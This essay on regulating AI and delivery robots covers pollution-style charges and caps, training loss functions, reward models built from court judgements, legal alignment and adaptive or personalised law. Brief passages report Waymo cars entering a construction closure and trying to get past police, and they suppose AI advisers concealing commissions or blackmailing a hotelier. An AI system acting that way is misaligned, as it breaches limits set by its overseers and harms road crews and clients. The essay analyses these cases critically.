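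Weitzman thought it infeasible to send producers an ideal schedule, with instructions for every state of the world, because it would be expensive to draw up, hard to understand and out of date by the time it was finished. He set aside simpler schedules mainly to keep to two familiar instruments. Kaplow and Shavell point out that people already use a schedule when they look up their income tax in a table. Software weakens Weitzman's objection further, since a robot's planner can evaluate a formula with fifty terms about as easily as it can check a speed limit.

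Kaplow and Shavell show that a charge equal to the *expected* harm does better than a cap even when the harm is uncertain, provided that whatever makes the harm large or small is unrelated to the company's costs. If the city thought damage of *h*²/2 and *h*² equally likely, it would charge 0.75*h*². A company with the higher gain would then choose 8. Net welfare would be 96 if the damage turned out low and 64 if it turned out high, against 75 and 62.5 under the strict cap of 5. The charge in the last row of the first table did badly because the city was confident in a wrong estimate of the harm.

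Some of Weitzman's reasons for preferring quantities still hold despite this reply. A pass-fail check can be much cheaper than continuous measurement. In his example, it is hard to measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a city can check that a robot has a speed governor far more easily than it can measure how long the robot delays each pedestrian.

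A schedule is also harder to apply when several companies cause the harm together. If ten robot operators share a pavement, the damage from one more robot depends on how many the other nine have sent out. Kaplow and Shavell accept that no operator would know its exact rate until the regulator added up everyone's totals, perhaps at the end of a week, but they think the charge would keep its general advantage.

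### Clustering at cut-offs

The American Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps. Manufacturers pay nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 on one rated just below that, and more at each further step, up to $7,700 on one rated below 12.5. Economists call such steps notches. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers precisely manipulate their fuel-economy ratings so that cars just qualify for a lower tax. They found the same manipulation at the notches in mandatory fuel-economy labels, where a tiny improvement can change the number that buyers see.

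Raising a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 20 gallons over 100,000 miles and cuts the tax by $1,000, or about $50 per gallon saved. Raising it from 22.5 to 23.4 saves about 170 gallons but leaves the tax unchanged. Under a constant charge of $2.17 a gallon, the average slope of the tax across its range, the first improvement would cut the tax by about $43 and the second by about $370.

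Clustering is not a problem in itself. The robot company clusters at the cap of 5, and in the original situation the city wants it there. Waste arises when one cut-off applies to many different products, so that some companies spend heavily on a trivial improvement while others skip a large and cheap one. A slope removes this waste, but companies are still tempted to distort the rating, since they gain a little by doing so at any rating instead of a lot near the cut-off.

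### Several goals, and use in training

A Pigouvian tax usually puts a price on one harm. A loss function can put many on the same scale:

*L* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is a measured harm and each *w* is its objective weight. Suppose a city charges robot operators 1 point for each minute of pedestrian delay and 200,000 points for each injury. An operator finds a route that would add 300 minutes of delay a week but prevent one injury every ten years. The new route would add 300 points a week for delay and save about 385 for injuries, so the operator should switch. If the city had capped each harm separately, an operator already at its delay cap could not switch, however many injuries the new route prevented.

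Adding harms together can hide who bears them. If 300 people are each delayed by a minute, the total is the same as if one wheelchair user is stranded for five hours. The city could square each person's delay in minutes before adding, which would score the first case at 300 and the second at 90,000. Whether to do so is a value judgment, and someone needs the authority to make it.

A developer can also use a loss function directly in training an AI system, by adding the government's formula to the company's own objective and training the software to minimise the sum. A tax, by contrast, works through managers, who receive a bill and change what the company does. For the robot company with its original gain, the software would minimise *h*² − 10*h*. The slope of this function is 2*h* − 10, so gradient descent would settle at *h* = 5.

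A cap with a fine of 50 can mislead the same optimiser. The slope is now *h* − 10 on both sides of the cap, so an optimiser that starts from 2 passes 5 without warning and stops at 10, where the fine cancels the entire gain. The company would have earned 37.5 by obeying the cap. Chance variation in delay would smooth the step and give some warning, and a competent engineer would program the cap as a boundary that the software may not cross. Developers can therefore use caps in training, but they first have to translate them into a form the optimiser can follow.

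Training on the formula requires a forecast of the harm, because the software is trained before the robots encounter real pedestrians. If the simulator contains no wheelchair users, training will not teach the robots to make room for them, even if the city has set a high penalty for obstructing them. The law has to specify whether the formula applies to the forecast harm or to the harm that later occurs on the street.

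### Before training, before release, or after the harm

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes three stages at which a rule can apply. A rule can constrain training, for instance by forbidding certain data, set conditions for the finished model before anyone uses it, or govern the results of using the model. The paper also separates the stage a rule governs from when officials check compliance, since a regulator may wait for something to go wrong before inspecting how a company built its model.

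Gillis and colleagues illustrate the choice with a lender that can adopt a risky or a conservative model. Its training data signal either a two-thirds probability of good times or certain bad times. The regulator wants risky lending after the first signal and conservative lending after the second, but the lender prefers risky lending after both. In the table, *c* is the regulator's cost of inspecting a model. Gillis and colleagues discuss the case in the third row but don't give its totals, which are worked out here.

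| Regime | Lender's expected profit | Regulator's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Harsh penalty after a bad result | 2.5 | 2 |
| Milder penalty after a bad result | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Inspection before release | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
| Inspection only after a bad result | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

Forbidding the lender to use the signal would achieve nothing here, since it would still lend riskily. The harsh penalty fails because it leaves the lender with a loss of 6 whenever risky lending ends badly, and a lender that bad luck could ruin will lend conservatively even when the regulator would like it to take the risk. The milder penalty takes away only the profit, and the lender then chooses as the regulator wants. The size of a penalty matters as much as its timing, which favours a penalty that rises with the harm over a fine set high to deter.

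However, the milder penalty works only because of the numbers chosen. Gillis and colleagues note that if good times could sometimes follow the bad signal, the lender might gamble on them, and even the largest penalty it could afford might not stop it. With unlimited penalties, a regulator could align the lender's interests by judging results alone, but real companies have limited assets. If a court could collect no more than 30 from the robot company, the charge of *h*²/2 would stop rising at 30. With the higher gain, the company would then go all the way to 20, as it did under the weak fine.

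Victims also fail to sue, or never learn who harmed them. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) compares a tax on expected harm with liability for actual harm. Under liability, injurers pay for the harm that occurs, so the state doesn't have to estimate it in advance, but they have less incentive to prevent harm if they can escape suit. In the paper's model, the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the missing suits. A city could apply this by charging operators for each recorded injury, plus a small amount per trip for injuries that won't be traced to an operator.

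Inspecting the finished model avoids these problems, and Gillis and colleagues consider it the distinctive opportunity algorithms offer. A human loan officer's judgement can't be written down in full before she uses it, but a regulator can run a lending model through a simulated recession before any customer applies. The inspection has to test the right property, though. In their example, the lender can choose a risky model, a conservative one, or an imprecise one that nobody wants. The two sides disagree only about the choice between the risky and conservative models. A test that measured only precision would reject the imprecise model but couldn't distinguish between the other two.

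### Hard limits on uncertain technology

Charges and tests both require some estimate of the harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies what to do when the regulator has very little information. In its model, a laboratory develops a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. The laboratory privately learns more as it goes, and the regulator does not know what it will learn or how quickly. The regulator can charge for the amount of development, which for AI might mean the computation used in training, but it can't make the charge depend on whether the technology later proves harmful. The paper looks for the scheme with the best worst-case outcome across all possible patterns of learning.

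Their first theorem is that an upfront fee combined with a hard quota achieves the best guarantee. The fee does not increase with further development below the quota, so it does not distort the laboratory's response to bad news. The model assumes that the laboratory is always at least as keen to continue as the regulator, so if bad news makes the laboratory stop early, the regulator would want to stop too. The laboratory must stop at the quota, however good the news is. The regulator sets the quota to maximize the total expected benefit to both sides, given what they know at the start.

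The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which a laboratory that has seen no disaster grows just confident enough at each stage to continue, while a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without a quota, the worst case for the regulator can be arbitrarily bad. In one example, both sides dislike risk, but this still happens because the regulator dislikes it more than twice as strongly. A tax that rises at a constant rate can fail in the same way.

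The theorem is compatible with Kaplow and Shavell, who tax the harm itself, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that such a tax is unavailable. They agree that payments tied to the eventual harm could in principle align the laboratory's interests perfectly, but exclude them because the harm may appear only in the distant future or exceed what the laboratory could pay. They also show that a tax that steepens sharply enough protects the regulator from unlimited losses, and they describe the quota as the limit of ever steeper taxes. So the result supports a penalty that becomes very steep at some point, and a hard quota is the simplest way to provide one.

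The guarantee also means that a quota sometimes halts a technology both sides would want to continue, because the regulator can't tell whether confidence in it is well founded. The model has only one laboratory and treats development as irreversible. When the regulator can also learn, a further theorem shows that the quota should rise as the regulator becomes more confident about safety and fall as it becomes more worried. An agency that took this advice would have to revise its quota quickly, which American rulemaking makes difficult.

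Governments can combine penalties that vary with the harm and outright bans. For example, a city could charge companies for the ordinary delays their robots cause and ban the robots from blocking a hospital entrance. The difficult cases arise when a company incurs very low penalties for delay but still violates the ban.

### Waymo's record and the construction closure

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California imposed its freeway ban in November because four Waymo cars had entered a construction closure or tried to get past police. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

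A loss function that counted only injuries would assign these incidents a loss of zero. One that counted expected injuries would assign them a small loss. Suppose each of the four cars had a 5% chance of hurting someone, for a total of 0.2 expected injury crashes. For every 100 injury crashes that comparable human drivers would have had, Waymo had 18. Compared with 82 avoided crashes, 0.2 is negligible, and taking the cars off the freeway looks like a mistake if their passengers switch to human drivers.

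That reasoning uses an average instead of a figure for freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its operating areas. The 82% covers all of the company's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about freeways and even weaker evidence about freeway construction zones.

It is also wrong about how a charge works, because a company with a low total still pays for each additional harm. A good record excuses a new harm only if the law compares the total with a threshold, such as "no more dangerous than a human driver", which makes the penalty a step again. With 18 crashes against a threshold of 100, Waymo could let its injury crashes rise more than fivefold before it owed anything.

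Even a well-designed charge would let a company pay to drive through a closure, and there are good reasons not to allow this. Weitzman argued that setting quantities is better than setting prices where people have to coordinate closely. Road crews step into a closed lane because they expect no cars in it. If one car in a thousand might come through, every crew would need lookouts and heavier barriers, so the first few breaches remove much of the closure's benefit. A police officer holding back traffic also needs drivers to stop without calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. And because Waymo's cars share software, they may all make the same mistake, whereas a human who drives into a closure is only one driver making it.

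It is cleaner for a regulator to have the software minimise the loss subject to a separate condition than to write the prohibition into the formula as a very large weight. The condition could be that a car may not enter a marked closure unless an official directs it to or it must enter to avoid hitting someone. With a weight of 10,000 points per entry, a company would still enter whenever it gained more than 10,000 points. Training with a huge weight could also make cars brake hard at any stray traffic cone.

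No learned system will obey such a condition every time, so the regulator must also decide how to respond to a breach, and the system's overall record is relevant to that decision. California barred Waymo from freeways but still let it drive on city streets. Suppose human drivers would have one injury crash a week on the freeway trips that Waymo can no longer make, and suppose the 82% reduction held there too. Each week of the ban would then lead to 0.82 extra injury crashes, which the state should weigh against the danger that an unrepaired fault poses to road crews and everyone else. Although a low total loss does not excuse the breach, it is a good reason to keep the restriction narrow and to lift it as soon as the repair works.

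## Reward models: legal judgement learned from examples

A loss function cannot easily measure whether a robot overtook an elderly walker considerately. Courts handle such questions with standards like "reasonable care", and there is a long record of how courts have applied them. A reward model trained on such a record, or on new judgements from a panel, can give software a score to use before it acts.

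### How a model turns comparisons into scores

Suppose an agency shows its inspectors two clips of a robot stuck behind a slow walker. In clip *a* the robot waits, and in clip *b* it squeezes past. Each inspector picks the better clip. The model then gives the clips scores, *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), chosen so that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that 88% of inspectors should prefer *a*. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The model calculates each score from the content of the clip, so it can also score new clips.

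If 60 of 100 inspectors prefer waiting, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If 90 prefer it, the gap is about 2.2. A robot that picks the highest-scoring action will wait every time in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show that the inspectors disagreed. A court that splits three to two also follows its majority, but the dissenting judges can publish their reasons, and lawyers learn that the question was close.

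Developers usually soften this by penalising the system for departing from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of strength τ, the odds of waiting become the starting odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/τ. A robot that initially waited half the time would wait 60% of the time if τ is 1, and 98% if τ is 0.1. But a robot that initially waited 1% of the time would wait only 1.5% of the time with τ at 1, although most inspectors wanted it to wait. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a model that starts out always choosing one option keeps choosing it, whatever the reward model has learned.

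With three or more options, a reward model may not give the majority's favourite the top score. Suppose three of five inspectors rank waiting first, passing wide second and passing close third, while the other two rank passing wide first, passing close second and waiting last. Waiting beats each alternative by three votes to two. But passing wide wins seven of its ten comparisons and waiting wins only six, so a model trained on all the comparisons scores passing wide highest. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the resulting ranking as equivalent to a Borda count, a voting system that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. It adds that training follows pairwise majorities under one assumption about how many people label each pair.

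An agency that picks a training method therefore also picks a voting system, probably without meaning to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this can encourage people to answer strategically. In the example, if two of the three inspectors who favour waiting falsely called passing wide the worst option, waiting would get the top score.

### Applying a standard in advance

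If the agency published a reward model of "reasonable care", a robot operator's software could use it to score each planned manoeuvre and reject those that scored too low. The operator would know what the law required before acting, as with a rule, but the agency would not have had to foresee the situation. A microdirective would turn the score into an instruction.

The agency would still have to set the cut-off between lawful and unlawful driving, because training does not determine one. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions. The agency could choose a clip of barely acceptable driving and require every manoeuvre to score at least as high in comparable conditions. That clip would then serve as the legal limit, and operators would dispute it as they now dispute speed limits.

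The wording of the inspectors' question matters too, because asking which robot looked safer would produce a different standard from asking which was more considerate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, that reasonable labellers may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

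### Law as training data

The legal scholar John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, proposed a much larger source of examples than a panel of inspectors. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) treats statutes, court opinions, contracts and the application of legal standards as data from which AI can learn what people want. Nay argues that any reward function is only a proxy, because nobody can state the value of every action in every situation. People who draft contracts face the same problem and fill the gaps with standards such as "reasonable" and "material".

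Nay compares a rule to an if-then statement written by a programmer, which needs no data but fails in situations the programmer missed. He compares a standard to a model that generalises from examples. In a later paper, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, he proposes that AI learn standards from how they have been applied in the past, so that developers can have the standards "implemented up front" without waiting for a court.

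Nay's main example is fiduciary duty, which binds people such as investment advisers who know more than the clients they serve. He likens the duty of care to an AI system's competence, and the duty of loyalty to its faithful pursuit of the client's aims. Suppose an AI adviser can choose between two nearly identical funds, one of which costs the client $300 more and pays the adviser's developer a $500 commission. The contract doesn't mention commissions. Fiduciary law gives the client all gains that arise from the relationship unless the two sides agree otherwise. The adviser therefore gains nothing by hiding the commission, and does best to disclose it and ask the client how to proceed.

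A developer could turn decided cases like this into pairs in which disclosure ranks above concealment. If the model generalised well, it would also give a low score to a kickback that no contract or court had mentioned, such as free computing time. However, Nay accepts that an AI that is perfectly loyal to one client may harm everyone else, so he would use public law, such as criminal law, to teach the system what it should not do for anybody.

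Court records are awkward training data for reward models. Training requires comparisons, but an opinion usually judges one act, so someone has to supply the better or worse alternative. The sample is also skewed. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Silicon Formalism* that most cases end without a published opinion. A million considerate robot trips would produce no case law, and a model trained on opinions would mostly learn from conduct that was bad enough, or unclear enough, to litigate.

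### Legal alignment and jurisprudence

Others have since developed the idea into a field called legal alignment, which tries to design AI systems that follow the law. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, thinks earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises bad AI and neglected its use as a coach. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the room costs $1,000. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would direct it to serve the user rather than seek a higher commission for OpenAI. Contract law's gap-filling methods would help it work out, from past bookings and common practice, whether the user wants to be near the race. Criminal law would stop it from blackmailing the hotelier into a discount.

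Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey legal alignment in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They propose using the content of law as a target, methods of legal interpretation to handle ambiguous instructions, and legal structures such as agency to address problems of trust. They describe legal alignment as a lower bound on good behaviour. A developer also has to decide whose law applies, such as the law where the servers are, where the user lives or where the harm occurs.

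In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo argues that judges and AI developers both have to extend past examples to cases nobody foresaw. He compares precedent to training data and pairs two alignment methods with two theories of judging. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and an AI grades answers against them. Caputo pairs this with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret past decisions through the principles that best justify them. In case-based alignment, the system compares a new situation with a store of decided ones. He likens this to Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy, in which people can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

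### Obeying the law and replacing its text

Whether a reward model has legal force or only helps train AI to obey existing law matters when its scores conflict with a court's ruling. Suppose a robot squeezes past a walker, who falls. The model had scored the manoeuvre as acceptable, but a judge finds it careless. The operator is liable if the model was only an aid to obeying the law, because the score was simply wrong. But if the score is itself the law, the operator complied by definition and the judge cannot rule otherwise.

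Most of these authors defend learned models only as an aid to law. Nay does not want AI to make or enforce law, and Kolt and colleagues state that legal alignment is "not a substitute for legal regulation". Their arguments do not easily support replacing legal text with a model. Law is appealing as training data largely because courts and legislatures keep correcting it, and a model that replaced the text would end those corrections.

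As a compromise, a legislature could presume that an operator whose robot scored above the cut-off had taken reasonable care, and let the injured person rebut this in court. Operators would get most of the advance notice, and judges would keep producing decisions that the agency could use to retrain the model. The weight the presumption deserved would depend on how often the model was right.

### How accurately models apply legal standards

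The clearest results come from experiments that gave models the same case as human judges. In one by Klerman and Spamann, 61 American federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. A court had put the injured passenger's pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which applies the rule that the law of the place where the accident happened governs. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case governs, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived. The experimenters also varied which party seemed more sympathetic.

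Posner and Saran gave the same papers to GPT-5 200 times and to seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1's 50% came from applying the South Dakota standard correctly every time and the Wyoming rule incorrectly every time, apparently because it always chose the law of the parties' home state. A regulator that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have approved it. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, used a war-crimes appeal and found that GPT-4o, much like law students, followed precedent more closely than judges did.

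The perfect scores are weaker evidence about standards than they seem, because the experimenters designed the standard to have one right answer. Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the hospital treatment were all in Kansas, and Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard may allow that. If so, some of the decisions counted as judges' errors were legitimate uses of discretion.

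The results differ for more open standards. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people and 26 models from 2024 and 2025 on 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied much less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly every model answered 24 hours, which treats a standard as if it were a rule.

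The medians also differed in ways that tended to favour governments and companies:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues call these patterns preliminary. Some of the gap may come from models recalling actual law, since the American immigration statute sets a 90-day period for removal. Such recall would make the models better at predicting officials' decisions but worse substitutes for a jury.

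Unlike the two experiments above, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models themselves, using 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Guessing would score 50%. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best purpose-built reward models. Size explains much of that difference. One purpose-built model with 8 billion parameters scored 78%, while the general model of the same size and family scored 76%. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer raised its score to 91.8%, but no reference answer exists for a new case.

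An error rate of 13% would be too high for a binding verdict, and the pairs were easier than contested cases. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if it had a clear difference in quality and a human checker agreed with the automatic score. Even so, when people judged a sample again without seeing the earlier labels, agreement was only about 80%. Some of the measured model error is therefore disagreement among people, which better models would not remove.

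Grading a model's reasons also helps. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) trained one model with a reward only for correctly predicting a court's final order, and another with a reward for the quality of its legal reasoning. The second predicted more orders correctly but took more than twice as long to train. *LexReward* (2026) also scores reasoning, with separate scores for style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning. An agency that collected only its inspectors' choices would lose useful information about why they made them.

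### When past judgements were unjust

The Kansas cap is a good test because many judges seem to have disliked it. It would have left the passenger with a third of the losses the court found. The law required the judges to apply the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges were trying to do justice. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down for violating the right to a jury trial.

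A reward model trained on the text of Kansas law before 2019 would have applied the cap, while one trained on what these judges did would have learned to avoid it and to repeat any mistakes they made. People disagree about whether such caps are unjust, since they also limit excessive jury awards. The agency would be taking a side in that disagreement when it chose either the text or the judges' practice as the source of labels.

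Correcting a trained reward model is harder than correcting the law. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 past decisions upheld an unjust practice and 50 rejected it, which gives a score gap of 2.94 in its favour. The highest court then declares the practice unlawful. That ruling legally overrides the 950 decisions, but adding it to the training data as one more example only lowers the gap to 2.92. Caputo's comparison of precedent with training data fails here because courts rank precedents by authority, while a standard reward model counts them. The developer would have to relabel or remove the old decisions and find later ones that relied on them.

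Bias can also enter less visibly, without any unjust law. Across all 25 questions, Patel and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. The differences were small, with average similarity of 0.702 to white respondents and 0.686 to others. But a law that applied the same model to every case would bias every decision in the same direction, whereas juries vary from case to case.

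### A case unlike any in the data

Suppose the agency trained its model on 20,000 clips of ordinary pavements, in which robots that stopped for crowds scored well and robots that drove into the road scored badly. Then a theatre catches fire and people pour out. A robot outside stops, as it has learned to, and blocks the exit. It should have driven into the road. The model still produces a score for each option, but the agency can't tell from the scores that no training clip resembled this situation.

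A human official would think about what the standard is for. Caputo observes that values matter more to a judge when a case differs from precedent in important ways. This suggests giving the model written principles as well as clips, such as the principle that escape routes should be kept clear. Kolt and colleagues thought in early 2026 that AI could not yet make the complex normative judgements that reasoning by analogy requires. The strong results on the Kansas case don't refute them, because the judges and models there were given the relevant law.

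The agency could also train several models and refer a case to an official when their scores differ. This would catch some unfamiliar cases but miss others, because models can agree even where people don't. On the landlord question, models from six developers gave almost the same answer while people's answers varied. Models that share training data may all misjudge the fire with high confidence. The law would therefore have to let the operator depart from the score in an emergency, and a firefighter's order to move the robot would have to override the score.

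## Rules that a model issues and updates

A trained reward model's standard and a published loss function's weights stay fixed until someone retrains the model or amends the function. Other proposals would let the content of the law change without another vote. In the most cautious version, legislators write every alternative and a measurement determines which one applies. In the boldest version, the legal text is itself a learning algorithm, and nobody knows what it will require next year.

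### Laws with triggers written in advance

Pensions that rise with inflation already change without a vote. Skladany proposes the same technique for AI in *Adaptive AI Laws*. Legislators would pass laws now for several possible futures, and each law would take effect only if its future arrived. If job losses mounted, one law might bring in extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grew, another might improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Some provisions would be sliding scales, such as a tax on the wealthy that rises with income inequality.

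Skladany would also apply triggers to AI models. For example, once models reached a set benchmark, developers could no longer train them on material about human behavioural weaknesses, such as how the framing of a choice sways people.

The law depends heavily on the measurement here, although the machine decides nothing. If the unemployment provisions start when the jobless rate reaches 7%, a recession unrelated to AI would start them too. If the law instead required 7% unemployment caused by AI, someone would have to establish the cause, and the law would no longer be automatic. A false trigger hardly matters for unemployment benefits, since people without work need money whatever the cause. It would do more harm with the ban on training material, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to keep its score just below it. Triggers therefore work best with statistics that the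 regulated companies can't easily move, and with responses that are useful even if the cause is unclear.

Skladany argues that AI companies would gain stability, since they would know in advance how the law would respond to what they build. He also reassures legislators that they could always amend the schedule. These benefits conflict because a company can plan around a schedule only if it expects the schedule to last.

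### Duties that start when AI can perform them

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose an "automatability trigger" that would delay a legal duty until AI could perform it below a set price. They cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. They expect AI to take over much compliance work, including testing models, watching for security incidents and writing reports to regulators.

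O'Keefe and Frazier's example is a bill against exporting the weights of dangerous models without authorisation. It would cover a model that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that either raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halved the cost of doing so. Testing for this now relies heavily on human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The bill would therefore take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every affected firm for at most $10,000 per model, wrongly flag at most 1% of safe models, and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. They offer these numbers as placeholders.

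People would still have to check the results of a test this accurate. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the test would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 10 safe ones, so about half of the flagged models would be safe. The 1% miss rate would also be hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate was no more than 1%, officials would need to run the test on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss. That many may never exist, and building them to validate the test would be unwise. The Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the law inactive.

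O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that such a law could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools to detect them. They also warn that someone could use the automated test as a reward signal to train a model to be good at engineering pathogens. Their trigger suits reporting duties better, because a late start there does little damage. For pathogens, a legislature could add a deadline, so that the duty begins after two years even if nobody has built the test.

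Some duties will remain burdensome however capable AI becomes. AI cannot shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model's weights, and a data centre will still need physical guards.

O'Keefe and Frazier would also let regulators reward firms that properly use an approved compliance tool, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption in court that they complied unless someone proves otherwise. A firm that fed the tool misleading information would lose this protection. The tool's output would then help determine who is treated as having obeyed the law, although a person could still overrule it. They also imagine a company's AI asking a regulator's AI for guidance and getting an answer almost at once. If that answer were binding, it would be a microdirective.

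### Microdirectives and personalised law

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict that lawmakers will set complex goals and machines will translate them into a vast catalogue of simple commands. When someone faces a legal choice, a machine will pick the command that fits and send it to them. A delivery robot approaching a school in the rain might receive the instruction "3.5 km/h until the next corner". Such a command would combine the advance notice of a rule with the flexibility of a standard.

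Casey and Niblett conclude that the trade-off between rules and standards will disappear. In Kaplow's terms, the extra cost of writing each rule falls almost to zero, so even the robot that crosses a frozen harbour once in ten years could have its own speed limit. Someone still has to decide what the law is for, because a model told only to minimise injuries would keep every robot in its depot.

Legislators may not be able to settle this in advance. Klass argues in *Tailoring ex Machina* that people work out their goals partly by examining the means of achieving them, and revise or abandon some goals as they do. A council might give the model weights for delay and danger, find that it sends robots down quiet residential streets all night, and only then realise that it also cares about residents' sleep. The council could add a weight for noise, but it would have to keep reviewing the results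 and voting on changes, so microdirectives would reduce the work of drafting much more than the work of deliberation.

Microdirectives also require a lot of observation. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) lists advances in surveillance among the things that make them possible. A robot already carries cameras and reports its position, so tailoring its instructions needs little new data, but tailoring instructions to pedestrians would require tracking them.

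A microdirective can depend on who someone is as well as where they are. In *What Is Personalized Law?*, Ben-Shahar (2022) defends this idea, which he developed in a book with Ariel Porat. Dangerous drivers would have lower speed limits, and poorer or less educated consumers would have longer to withdraw from a contract. The minimum age for driving or buying alcohol could depend on a personal safety score.

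One objection to personalised law is that the law should treat people equally. Ben-Shahar replies that ignoring relevant differences between people is itself unjust. He adds that personalised law would weigh many factors, such as income and past behaviour, so no one would be treated merely as a member of a group. This answers the charge of crude stereotyping better than it answers the worry that people couldn't check whether they were being treated fairly. Under a uniform speed limit of 50 km/h, any driver can see whether the police are treating her like her neighbour. If her limit is 46 and his is 57, she can't tell whether the difference is justified or an error. Personal limits also put cars on the same road at different legal speeds, which makes overtaking more common.

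Ben-Shahar accepts several restrictions on personalised law. He thinks it is poorly suited to constitutional rights, and hard to apply to family life or privacy, where the information is sensitive and difficult to check. He also says it must not label people more dangerous because of past discrimination against them. That condition is difficult to meet. For example, if a city neglected the roads in a poor district, people living there would have more crashes and lower safety scores.

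Most of these problems are smaller when the law applies to machines. A robot that needs twice as much distance to stop as another should have a lower speed limit, and this unequal treatment does not offend the robot's dignity because it has none. The companies that own the robots can still demand fair treatment, but they can also afford to test whether they are getting it.

### Regulations that contain a learning algorithm

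A model that never changes could produce a catalogue of microdirectives. Cuéllar and Huq consider laws in which the model keeps learning, and give four examples. They describe each in a few sentences, so the division below is partly inferred.

| Instrument | What the law fixes | What the algorithm may change |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering tool | The updating method, and protection from liability for banks that use it | Which activity looks suspicious |
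| Emissions standard | The learning procedure and the reward it pursues | The emissions targets |
| Vaccine allocation | The goal, such as the greatest reduction in an epidemic | Who receives doses, and when |
| Refugee selection | The tool, and the test of an acceptable decision | Which people or families it selects |

The money-laundering tool would use Bayesian updating, which revises a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a launderer. A run of deposits just under the reporting limit appears in 40% of launderers' accounts and 0.2% of honest ones. The pattern is 200 times as common among launderers, so it raises the probability that an account belongs to one from 0.01% to about 2%. If the law required a report above 1%, the bank would file one. Launderers might then change their methods until only 4% of their accounts showed the pattern. With the new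 figure, the probability would be only 0.2%, and the tool would stop flagging such accounts without anyone amending the statute.

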